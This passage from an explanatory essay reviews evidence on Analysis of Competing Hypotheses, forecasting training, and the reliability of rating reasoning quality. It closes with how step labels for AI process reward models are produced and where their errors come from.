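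The crude scores can also make analysts disagree even when they see the evidence the same way. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and three count more heavily against B. Each analyst gives A a total of −5. But ACH does not define "highly inconsistent", so they score the three items against B differently. The first analyst gives each item −2, for a total of −6, and concludes that A is more likely. The second gives two items −2 and one −1, for a total of −5, and finds a tie. The third gives each item −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B.

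### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel and colleagues tested the method on 50 UK intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months in the job. They randomly chose half to receive the agency's ACH training and then use the method on a test problem. The other half did the problem in any way they liked and had the training afterwards.

The problem concerned a man from an invented region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population: Acanda 5 per cent, Bango 20, Conda 30 and Dengo 45. They also knew how common 12 attributes were in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or practising a certain religion, and which of these the man had. If the attributes are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 per cent chance that he was Conda, 31 per cent that he was Dengo, 15 that he was Bango and 8 that he was Acanda.

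The researchers measured how far each analyst's four probabilities were from these figures. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it. Random numbers would have given an error of 0.33, but answering 25 per cent for every tribe would have given about 0.13, which is lower than the average in either group. One reason is that the analysts' four probabilities added up to far more than 100 per cent, averaging 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it.

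The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.02 with ACH to a loss of 0.11, so the result is compatible with a small benefit but not a large one. The experiment was also too small to establish that ACH does harm. It would have needed nearly 80 analysts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size observed.

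Dhami, Belton and Mandel then went through what the same analysts had written while they worked.

| | Used ACH | Used no set method |
|---|---|---|
| Considered all 12 attributes | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of which attributes were most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
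| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

A supervisor who marked the analysts on the first three rows would have given the ACH group much better marks, although that group was no better at finding the right tribe. The method improved the steps it prescribed, but those steps did not include using the sizes of the tribes, and hardly any analysts did so.

Someone who weighed all 12 attributes perfectly but ignored the sizes of the tribes would pick Acanda and give it a probability of 36 per cent. Acanda is actually the least likely of the four tribes, because only one inhabitant in 20 belongs to it.

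Counting inconsistencies doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose an analyst marks an attribute as inconsistent with a tribe if fewer than half of its members would match the man. Acanda, Bango and Conda then tie with five inconsistencies each, while Dengo, actually the second most likely, comes last with seven. If she drops the two attributes that count against every tribe and counts an inconsistency twice when only 10 per cent of the tribe would match, Conda correctly comes first. If she also treats 40 per cent as neutral because it is close to half, Conda ties with Dengo. The method has no rule for deciding which of these choices is right.

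Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group followed the counting rule and relied solely on inconsistent evidence. Another 19 added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which makes more sense. The experiment is therefore evidence of what happens when an agency trains analysts in ACH and tells them to use it. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if they all followed ACH exactly, though the calculations above give little reason to expect better results.

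One result clearly favoured the method. After the task, the analysts rated how useful each attribute was for identifying the tribe. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the attributes' real usefulness in the ACH group, against 0.17 in the other group. Rating each item against every hypothesis seems to help people see which evidence matters. But within the ACH group, analysts who were better at judging usefulness did not give more accurate probabilities. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this is because the counting rule is a poor way to turn ratings into a conclusion.

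### Verbal evidence, order effects and the layout of the matrix

Analysts rarely get exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence that looked more like real intelligence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to decide in six cases whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants, graded with a letter for reliability and a number for credibility. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ACH or no set method.

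These cases had no correct answer, so Karvetski and Mandel tested whether participants' judgments were consistent. Before seeing the cases, participants had given the probability they attached to each phrase and grade. Karvetski and Mandel applied Bayes' rule to those probabilities and compared the results with the participants' own conclusions. The results and conclusions agreed on the more likely answer 65 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. ACH users were slightly less consistent when the same case was repeated with the two answers swapped. Their probabilities differed by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.18 in the other group, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

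The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant who is right half the time should not favour either hypothesis in the matrix, but evidence of this kind moved the ratings about a third as much as evidence that participants thought certain.

Karvetski and Mandel describe two other experiments with similar results. In Whitesmith's experiment, published in 2019, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. In the other, Karvetski, Mandel and a colleague had people judge probabilities before and after using ACH. Afterwards, their judgments were less consistent with one another and no more accurate than those of a control group. The ACH users also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate evidence, which is like treating two newspaper reports from one source as two confirmations.

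*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested only the layout of the matrix. The researchers gave 161 university students and staff two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, with the consistency ratings already filled in. The ratings were arranged so that people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis and people who took account of contrary evidence would choose the other. With hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, 62 per cent made the choice that suggested confirmation bias, compared with 39 per cent with hypotheses in rows. Plain text did about as badly as the ACH layout, at 67 per cent.

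One possible explanation is that people read across a row more easily than down a column, so putting each hypothesis in a row makes it easier to take in all the evidence about it. The result comes from a single task and needs to be replicated, but swapping the table's rows and columns takes no extra work.

The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Only 19 per cent relied on supporting evidence alone, while 66 per cent balanced evidence on both sides. If most analysts already weigh evidence on both sides, a method for reducing confirmation bias has little bias to correct, and one that has them ignore supporting evidence could make their judgments worse.

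### The case for the method

ACH did better in earlier tests. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (Federation of American Scientists, 2006) reports that Robert Folker of the US Air Force compared it with less formal approaches in 2000 and found significant advantages. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues objected that most experiments on confirmation bias used abstract problems with only a few items of evidence, unlike complex analysis. In 2008 they reported that, in their own experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. However, the experiment had only 24 participants, spread over four conditions.

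Mandel or Dhami also co-wrote most of the unfavourable studies, so results from other researchers, such as Whitesmith's, are useful. In another study, *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman and colleagues, 2021), 191 law students read about a suspect who seemed guilty and chose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so again there was little bias for the method to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

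Defenders of the method can argue that the tribes and graffiti problems are too unlike analysts' work, where evidence is ambiguous, sources lie, and nobody supplies a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues accept the difference but see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should help with a harder one.

That reply is persuasive about the counting rule, which is no more valid when the evidence is vague, but it is weaker for the first two steps. All 25 analysts in the control group identified all four tribes as hypotheses, because the problem named them. At work, an analyst may never think of the true explanation, and being told to list alternatives might help her find it. The law students' experiment partly tested the search for evidence and found no benefit. None of the experiments described here tests well whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses they would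 have missed.

The other main defence is transparency. Heuer recommended ACH for controversial questions where analysts want an "audit trail" to show how they reached their judgment. A matrix lets a reviewer see which hypotheses and evidence an analyst considered. But in Dhami, Belton and Mandel's study, 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a reviewer who relied on the matrix would have misunderstood how they reached it. In the control group, the conclusion matched the written working in all 16 cases where the researchers could compare them.

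Heuer also thought that a matrix would help a team find out exactly where its members disagreed. This is plausible, and the experiments on people working alone are not evidence against it. An agency could use a shared matrix for this purpose without the counting rule.

### Forty-five minutes of probability training

The Good Judgment Project showed that brief instruction can improve real forecasts. Its researchers, including Tetlock and Mellers, entered a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports their results on 199 questions over two years, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

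In the first year they randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to:

- look at how often similar events had happened (the reference class)
- average estimates from models, polls and experts
- project trends forward
- watch for overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates

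Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid giving rival outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent.

Mellers and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

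Both courses improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. Among people forecasting alone in the first year, the average score (lower is better) for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Midway through the time a question was open, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36. These gains of up to a tenth are modest, but the training took less than an hour and its effect lasted through the forecasting year. The gains also remained after the researchers controlled for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

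In the second year, probability training again helped, but mostly forecasters who worked alone. Among those in teams, trained forecasters did slightly worse than untrained ones in a question's first week and scored the same in its last week. Perhaps teammates had already supplied some of what the course taught.

This experiment doesn't show which part of the course improved accuracy. The tournament also differed from the tests of ACH in its participants, questions and scoring, so it doesn't show how much better the training would be than ACH in a direct comparison. But the training did include advice that ACH lacks. A forecaster who starts with how often similar build-ups have led to war would not make the mistake in the invasion example.

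### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Organisations can also improve judgments without changing how people reason. Mandel and colleagues took the probabilities their 50 analysts had given for the four tribes and replaced each analyst's numbers with the closest set that added up to 100 per cent. For example, if an analyst had given 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120, they subtracted five points from each.

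This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each number by the analyst's total, which takes only a calculator, reduced it to 0.13. The correction also removed almost all of the difference between the ACH group and the control group. When the researchers averaged the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original 0.23.

Some of that improvement is weak evidence of the analysts' knowledge. Averaging many random answers pushes each probability towards 25 per cent, and an answer of 25 per cent for every tribe scores about 0.13. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. But adding analysts also made the group average rank the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random answers. Most of the reduction in error came from averaging the answers of just two or three analysts.

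An agency that keeps records of what happened can make another correction. If events its analysts call 70 per cent likely happen 85 per cent of the time, it can publish 85 per cent whenever they say 70. Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were too cautious in this way, and that making them more extreme removed much of the bias. Making probabilities add up needs no record of results, so an agency can do it even for judgments that nobody will ever be able to score.

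Evidence from real intelligence work also supports averaging. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a classified prediction market, where US analysts made forecasts and could see the group's combined estimate. Those forecasts were substantially more accurate than those analysts had reached in the usual way on the same questions.

### What makes a step useful

An organisation needs to ask whether a step is valid for its problem before requiring it. Counting inconsistencies can work reasonably well when the hypotheses start out about equally likely and the pieces of evidence are about equally strong, but not when one hypothesis is much more likely than the others at the start. Starting from a reference class is valid if the past cases resemble the present one. Making the probabilities of rival outcomes add up to 100 per cent is valid whenever the outcomes exclude one another and cover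 every possibility.

Requiring a valid step can be useless if people already take it. Telling analysts to consider all the hypotheses made no difference when the problem listed them. An instruction to use base rates could have helped, because 12 of the 25 analysts without a set method ignored the tribes' sizes, even though they were printed in front of them.

The most useful steps give people a fact, a hypothesis or someone else's view that they lack. Averaging, for example, brings in other people's judgments. In the forecasting teams, members who commented more were also more accurate, and Mellers and colleagues credit information sharing and discussion.

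The same distinction applies to a checklist for medical diagnosis. Suppose a doctor is seeing a patient with chest pain and hasn't thought of a tear in the aorta. The item "consider other diagnoses" leaves her to think of it herself, while a list of dangerous causes of chest pain that includes a torn aorta prompts her to consider it. If she had already thought of it, the list adds nothing. If the patient has a disease that isn't on the list, the list may falsely reassure her.

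People also have to use what they learn from a step when they draw their conclusion. ACH helped analysts learn which attributes were informative, but its counting rule discarded much of that information. An agency could keep the ratings and replace the count with Bayes' rule, or at least ask analysts to state the base rate first and then say how much the evidence changes their estimate.

An organisation can catch some bad steps before running an experiment by carrying out each step perfectly on a few problems with known answers and checking whether it gives the right result. Two items of evidence were enough to show that counting inconsistencies can fail. If a step passes, the next question is how many people already do it unprompted. An experiment is worth running only after that. It would randomly assign staff to use the step or not, in groups large enough to detect a realistic gain, and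 score their conclusions as well as their compliance.

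## Rating the quality of human reasoning

Anyone can see whether an intelligence report has a paragraph on rival hypotheses, but scoring the report's compliance with Directive 203 also takes a judge to decide whether the paragraph is any good. Two of the assumptions behind the directive are that different judges would agree on its quality and that better reasoning leads to more accurate conclusions.

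### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can apply the standards of Directive 203 consistently. They recruited 15 people who had experience marking essays and had finished or were studying for a research degree in the humanities. Over four days, each rater scored the same 64 reports, which volunteers and junior analysts had written about four invented intelligence problems. The raters used ODNI's rating scale but left out the standard on consistency with earlier reports, since there were none. Before scoring the reports, they spent two hours marking samples and discussing their differences until they agreed on how to apply the criteria.

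The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. The rest comes from some raters being harsher than others, and from each rater's quirks and lapses on particular reports. For a single rater,

*r* = *V*(reports) / [*V*(reports) + *V*(raters) + *V*(quirks and lapses)]

where *V* is the variance from each source. If *r* is 1, every rater gives a report the same score. If it is 0, the score depends only on the rater. Averaging the scores of *k* raters divides the last two variances by *k*, which raises the correlation to *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

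For a single rater, *r* was 0.37 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50), so nearly two thirds of the variation in one person's scores did not come from differences between the reports. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and above 0.75 excellent.

| Raters averaged | Intraclass correlation | Chance of ranking two reports correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 71% |
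| 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.77 | 84% |
| 15 | 0.90 | 90% |

The last column is calculated from the second, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that different people rate the two reports. "Correctly" means in the order that a very large panel would put them.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, which is just enough for "good" agreement. "Excellent" agreement takes six. If the true figure for one rater is at the bottom of the confidence interval, "good" takes five raters and "excellent" takes nine. Dropping the standard on charts and maps, which raters scored very inconsistently, improves agreement without adding raters. Without that standard, three raters reached an agreement of 0.76, almost as good as six raters using the full scale.

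Agreement on real reports could be higher because ODNI's evaluators have more practice, or lower because real problems are harder and editors have already removed the worst reports. Removing those makes the remaining reports more alike, which lowers the intraclass correlation even if the raters are just as careful. If the variance between reports were half as large, the correlation for a single rater would fall from 0.37 to 0.22.

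How much this matters depends on how an agency uses the scores. If it averages several hundred reports scored by many different people, most of the raters' errors cancel out, so it can still tell whether its reports are improving against the standards. But an agency that uses one rater's score for one report in an analyst's appraisal is mostly rewarding or punishing the analyst for luck.

Tim van Gelder, who worked on the research, explains that under ODNI's guidance two raters agree on a joint evaluation and a third checks it, so official practice differs slightly from averaging three independent scores. He also reports that when the 15 raters discussed the scale afterwards, they worried that it encouraged box-ticking. A tired rater may check that a report separates assumptions from evidence somewhere, without asking whether it does so properly. If all the raters did this, they would agree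 closely, but only about superficial features of the report.

### Choosing between two arguments

Researchers need problems with known solutions to find out whether better-rated reasoning leads to better answers. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) used 17 of them in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, including syllogisms, probability puzzles and photographs whose location the solver had to work out. Teams of 5 to 21 volunteers had two days to solve the problems and explain their answers. They wrote 279 arguments, averaging 162 words each.

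The researchers then showed raters two arguments about the same problem, without saying which answer was more accurate, and asked which team had justified its answer better. The novices were 218 untrained online workers. The six experts had taught logic and had finished or nearly finished a doctorate. They judged nine of the problems.

When two answers differed in accuracy, novices chose the argument for the more accurate one 62.2 per cent of the time and experts 74.4 per cent. Part of this gap arose because the two groups did not judge all the same problems. On the nine problems that both groups judged, novices chose the argument for the more accurate answer 66 per cent of the time and experts 76 per cent.

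Tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. Someone who recognised the better argument in a quarter of the pairs and guessed in the rest would score about the same as the novices' 62.2 per cent. Someone who recognised it in half the pairs and guessed in the rest would match the experts. A manager would back the less accurate answer about three times in eight when relying on one novice, and one time in four when relying on one expert. The percentages exclude pairs with equally accurate answers, and they don't measure how often a well-argued answer is right, because both answers in a pair can be wrong.

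| Problem | Average share correct | Novices chose better answer | Experts chose better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual pattern puzzle | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Criticising an argument | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Identifying an object | 75% | 65% | 90% |
| Understanding a text | 75% | 69% | 87% |
| Drawing conclusions from data | 74% | 74% | 86% |
| Locating a photograph | 62% | 60% | 65% |
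| Logical principles | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Simple probability | 7% | 52% | 44% |

The probability problem shows how a bad argument can look good. A stranger without a flying licence belongs to one of two groups of 100 people. In group A, 20 per cent of people have a licence, and in group B, 60 per cent do. One team counted the people without a licence, 80 in A and 40 in B, and correctly gave a two-thirds chance that the stranger was from A. Another team's argument was longer and looked more technical because it wrote out Bayes' theorem in full notation, but it used the figures for people with a licence and arrived at 25 per cent. Hardly any team solved this problem, so most pairs contained two wrong answers, and the experts did slightly worse than chance.

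Raters also agreed more often than their accuracy can explain. Two novices chose the same argument 71 per cent of the time. If they had recognised the better argument in a quarter of the pairs and guessed in the rest, they would have agreed only 62 per cent of the time. Two experts agreed 81 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent by the same reasoning. The extra agreement probably comes from shared tastes that have little to do with accuracy. Some of it may be harmless, since the agreement figures appear to include pairs in which neither answer was better.

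A preference for longer arguments may be one of those tastes. Marcoci and colleagues calculated how often each argument won its comparisons and correlated this with the accuracy of its answer. The correlation was 0.41 when experts chose the winners and 0.34 when novices did. Word count alone had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy. The researchers also trained a statistical model to score arguments from features of the text. It did better than word count on new arguments about the same problems, but struggled to match it on new problems.

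### Known solutions and open questions

Someone who can solve a problem can rate arguments about it without judging the reasoning. A logic lecturer, for example, can work out a syllogism and choose whichever argument reaches the same conclusion, much as the AI checkers did when they had the answer key. Raters can't do this with a forecast made in January about whether a government will fall by December, because nobody can work out the answer in advance.

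Most of the problems also supplied all the information needed to solve them, so good reasoning usually led to the right answer. For some that needed outside knowledge, a solution was easy to verify once found. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Measuring Quality of General Reasoning* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a photograph taken in São Paulo. A team member who recognises the place can convince everyone with a link to Google Street View, whereas a forecaster can't offer such proof. The paper's higher scores, 68 per cent for novices and 78 for experts, are based on the majority's choice instead of each rater's.

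Two problems were more like forecasting, because the answer depended on a fact that reasoning alone could not settle. In one, teams had to predict the next move in a real game of checkers, and in the other, estimate the number of sweets in a jar. Novices chose the argument for the better answer 52 and 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The experts did not judge these two, since the researchers had given them problems close to their own field. Their 74 per cent therefore probably overstates accuracy on the questions intelligence analysts face.

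### What good forecasters write

Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence about open questions, because forecasters explain their predictions before anyone knows the answer. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues) used software to look for features of these explanations that were associated with accurate predictions.

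One quality rated was the use of comparison classes, also called reference classes. When forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which gives a starting point for a probability. The researchers trained a program to recognise explanations that use comparison classes from words such as "last", "average" and "between". Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52.

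Another feature was dialectical complexity, which means weighing conflicting views, typically with words like "however". Elaborative complexity instead means adding reasons for one side, with words like "moreover".

| Correlation with accuracy | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Number of forecasters | 485 | 1,948 (counted once per year) |

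In both tournaments these features predicted accuracy significantly better than the length of the explanation did, but they are still weak signs. If we take two forecasters at random and choose the one whose explanations score higher, we pick the more accurate one about 56 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.20, and about 60 per cent with 0.32, again assuming bell curves. The correlations come from averages over at least ten explanations per person, so a single explanation would be a weaker sign.

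Forecasters' own reports of whether they had used a comparison class correlated less strongly with accuracy than the program's analysis of what they wrote. In the project's fourth year, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used one. Ticking the box had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, while the program's measure had one of 0.33. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.29 with each other.

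In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology, to estimate the chance that each of 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences would be found again if the study were repeated. The participants discussed their estimates in groups of five and then revised them. Their average estimate was on the right side of 50 per cent for 21 of the 25 findings.

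The researchers sorted the participants' written reasons into 24 categories, such as sample size, plausibility and the reputation of the journal, and counted how many categories each person used. People who used more categories were somewhat more accurate. The number of categories accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in accuracy before the discussion and 15 per cent after it, though the second result just missed statistical significance.

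This is weak evidence because it comes from only 25 people. The 17 per cent is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.69. Wintle and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the count of reasons included some that people wrote only after the discussion. Nobody judged whether the reasons were good. For example, some participants trusted a finding more because the effect was large, while others thought a large effect was too good to be true, and each of these reasons added one to the count.

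### From a correlation to a requirement

Such findings don't show that accuracy would improve if every forecast had to cite a comparison class or every reviewer had to give at least five kinds of reason. Able people may write better explanations and make better predictions without the first causing the second. In the replication study, participants who did better on a statistics quiz also made more accurate predictions, at least after the discussion. Someone who understands statistics can probably also think of more things that might be wrong with a study.

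Skill alone could produce correlations as large as those in the forecasting tournaments. Suppose skill correlates at 0.57 with both citing comparison classes and accuracy, and citing them has no effect on accuracy. Citing them would then correlate with accuracy at 0.57 × 0.57, or 0.32, the same as in the Good Judgment Project. Requiring everyone to cite a comparison class would not improve accuracy, because it would not make anyone more skilled.

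The real effect is probably not zero, since advice on comparison classes was part of the probability training that improved forecasts. But we can't infer its size from the correlation. A rule also applies to people who would not have taken the step unprompted, and they may choose past cases that don't resemble the present one.

An experiment in the project's fourth year tested what happens when forecasters answer for their process. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, gave 1,850 forecasters the same training and randomly assigned them to be judged on their accuracy, their process or both. Half of the process score came from four kinds of behaviour that had gone with accuracy in the previous three years:

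- how many forecasts people made per question
- how many links they included in their explanations
- how often they clicked on news stories
- how many key comments they wrote

The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the comments were and how well they applied the training. On average, about 11 people rated each comment.

The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and compared the Brier scores of those averages, where lower is better. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on both 0.30, and the group judged on process 0.33. When forecasters were scored individually, the difference between groups was much smaller, about 0.02, and only just statistically significant. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the recommended practices were more accurate, but the group judged on process, which had the strongest incentive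 to use them, did worst.

Forecasters wrote longer explanations when they were judged on process. Karvetski and colleagues report that trained forecasters working alone that year averaged 62 words per explanation if they were judged on process and 46 if they weren't, with almost identical accuracy. In teams, the averages were 73 and 54 words, and those judged on process were slightly less accurate.

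Readers found the process group's comments more persuasive, changing their own forecasts after reading 10.6 per cent of them, compared with 8.2 per cent of comments from the group judged on accuracy. The improvement per change was about the same for both groups. Since most changes were improvements, the process group's comments helped readers more overall, which matters in an organisation where people rely on one another's work.

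This experiment compared rewarding process with rewarding accuracy, so it doesn't show that a process requirement is worse than no requirement. Chang and colleagues also accept that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. But they chose the behaviours from three years of data on the same kind of task, which is far more evidence than most organisations have for the steps they require.

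A correlation is enough for an agency that only wants to decide whose forecasts to trust. It can give more weight to forecasters who cite past cases, whether or not citing them helps, because it is choosing among explanations that people have already written. But if it announces this rule, forecasters who never looked for past cases have a reason to mention some, and the agency will find it harder to tell them from those who did look.

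## Labelling the steps of an AI's reasoning

A process reward model learns from labelled steps, so it also learns the labels' mistakes. It needs far more labels than panels of human raters usually produce. The 15 people who marked intelligence reports scored 960 in four days, while the best-known collection for AI reasoning has about 800,000 labels. Developers have therefore looked for cheaper sources of labels, each of which tends to introduce its own kind of error.

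### Human labels

OpenAI released that collection, PRM800K, in 2023. To make it, Lightman and colleagues had people read solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition-style maths problems. The labellers marked a step "positive" if it was correct and made progress, "neutral" if it was ambiguous or valid but unhelpful, and "negative" if it was wrong or unreasonable. They could see the right final answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

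For nearly all of the data collection, labellers first had to pass a 30-question test by agreeing with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time. The researchers gave them more test questions during the work and removed those whose quality fell too far. The researchers collected 1.09 million labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" mostly collected labels for solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from its current reward model. Each of these solutions contained at least one mistake that the model had missed, so its labels were especially informative. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

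Labellers stopped at the first negative step, partly to save work. Without an answer key, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so labelling the steps up to that point takes little extra effort. Stopping there also made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, because labels on later steps would have given process supervision an even larger information advantage.

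It is also unclear what a label on a step after an error would mean. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates *x* = 2 when *x* should be 3, and then does valid algebra with the wrong number. Uesato and colleagues marked all such steps incorrect, while other developers delete them, so anyone combining datasets has to convert the labels first.

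Annotators who stop at the first error may reject a proof for a harmless slip, like most of those in the physics solutions with right answers. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts with doctoral-level training read 888 AI-written proofs to the end, which takes longer but avoids this problem. The experts separated recoverable errors, such as slips in notation, from the first fatal one, which invalidates the argument.

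Experts disagree more about where a solution goes wrong when the problem is harder. ProcessBench is a test set of 3,400 solutions in which a checker must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. To build it, Zheng and colleagues gave each candidate solution to three experts and added up to two more if they disagreed. They discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which removed about 30 per cent of the candidates. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on 67 per cent of the flawed solutions to school problems, but on only 48 per cent of those to the hardest olympiad problems. The published labels are therefore more reliable than one expert's would be, but the test set leaves out many of the solutions that experts find hardest to judge.

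### Sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) described a way to label steps without human labellers. A program cuts off a solution after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. Many developers turn this score into a yes-or-no label by counting a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

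A wrong step can score well if the model corrects it later. Suppose pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack, and the question is what 12 pens cost. A solution begins, "Twelve pens make three packs." In six of eight continuations, the model corrects this to four packs and answers £8, so the false step scores 0.75. On a hard problem, a correct step can score zero if the model is too weak to finish from there.

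Both mistakes can be common under the yes-or-no rule. If a model recovers from a wrong step 20 per cent of the time, at least one of eight continuations will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent, so the step will probably be labelled correct. If the model can finish from a right step only 5 per cent of the time, all eight continuations will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, so the step will probably be labelled wrong. Sampling more continuations would get more right steps labelled correct, but also more wrong ones.

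A continuation measures how likely the model is to succeed from a given step. That helps in deciding which unfinished solution to pursue, but unlike the step's correctness, this likelihood depends on the model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K. The models' labels matched the human ones on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps, and the largest model did slightly worse than the smallest.

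Xie and colleagues then had another model read the successful continuations and discount any that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. This raised agreement to between 67 and 71 per cent. The filtering does not help when a weak model fails to complete the solution from a correct step, because the failed continuation contains no sign that the step was correct.

Sampling continuations to label steps also takes a lot of computing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SAPO* that 10,000 problems with ten solutions each and eight steps per solution would take 800,000 continuations at one per step. Eight per step would take 6.4 million. Their method uses a reward model to estimate where the first error is and samples continuations only around that point, which cuts computing by a factor of two to three.

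### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares three sources of labels by training the same kind of reward model on each. The team labelled one set of solutions twice, first with sampled continuations and then with a language model that judged each step. The third source was the human labels in PRM800K.

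The table gives the resulting models' F1 scores on ProcessBench. Here, F1 is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model finds the exact first error and the percentage of sound solutions it passes. A model that flags or passes every solution scores zero.

| Source of labels | Training samples | School problems | Hardest olympiad problems | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
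| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Continuations gave the best labels for school problems, which the model could usually finish, and by far the worst for olympiad problems. A right answer is also weaker evidence of sound steps when problems are hard. In ProcessBench, whose solutions come from older open models, 3.5 per cent of the solutions that reached the right answer to school problems had a flawed step, compared with 52 per cent for the hardest problems.

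Models that learn from continuations can end up checking answers instead of steps. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on solutions with a right answer but a flawed step. A model trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the error in 4 per cent of them, while one trained on PRM800K found it in 38 per cent. But a third model, trained on the team's own sampled continuations, was slightly better than the other two at picking right answers from a batch. Developers who test a step checker only by the answers it picks could therefore choose the one that is worst at checking steps.

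To fix this, they kept a solution only if the labels from continuations and from the model judge put the first error at the same step. This filter kept about 40 per cent of the data. A reward model trained on the filtered data was about as good at finding errors as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the labels from continuations. The team's 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a larger filtered set of 1.5 million samples, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench.

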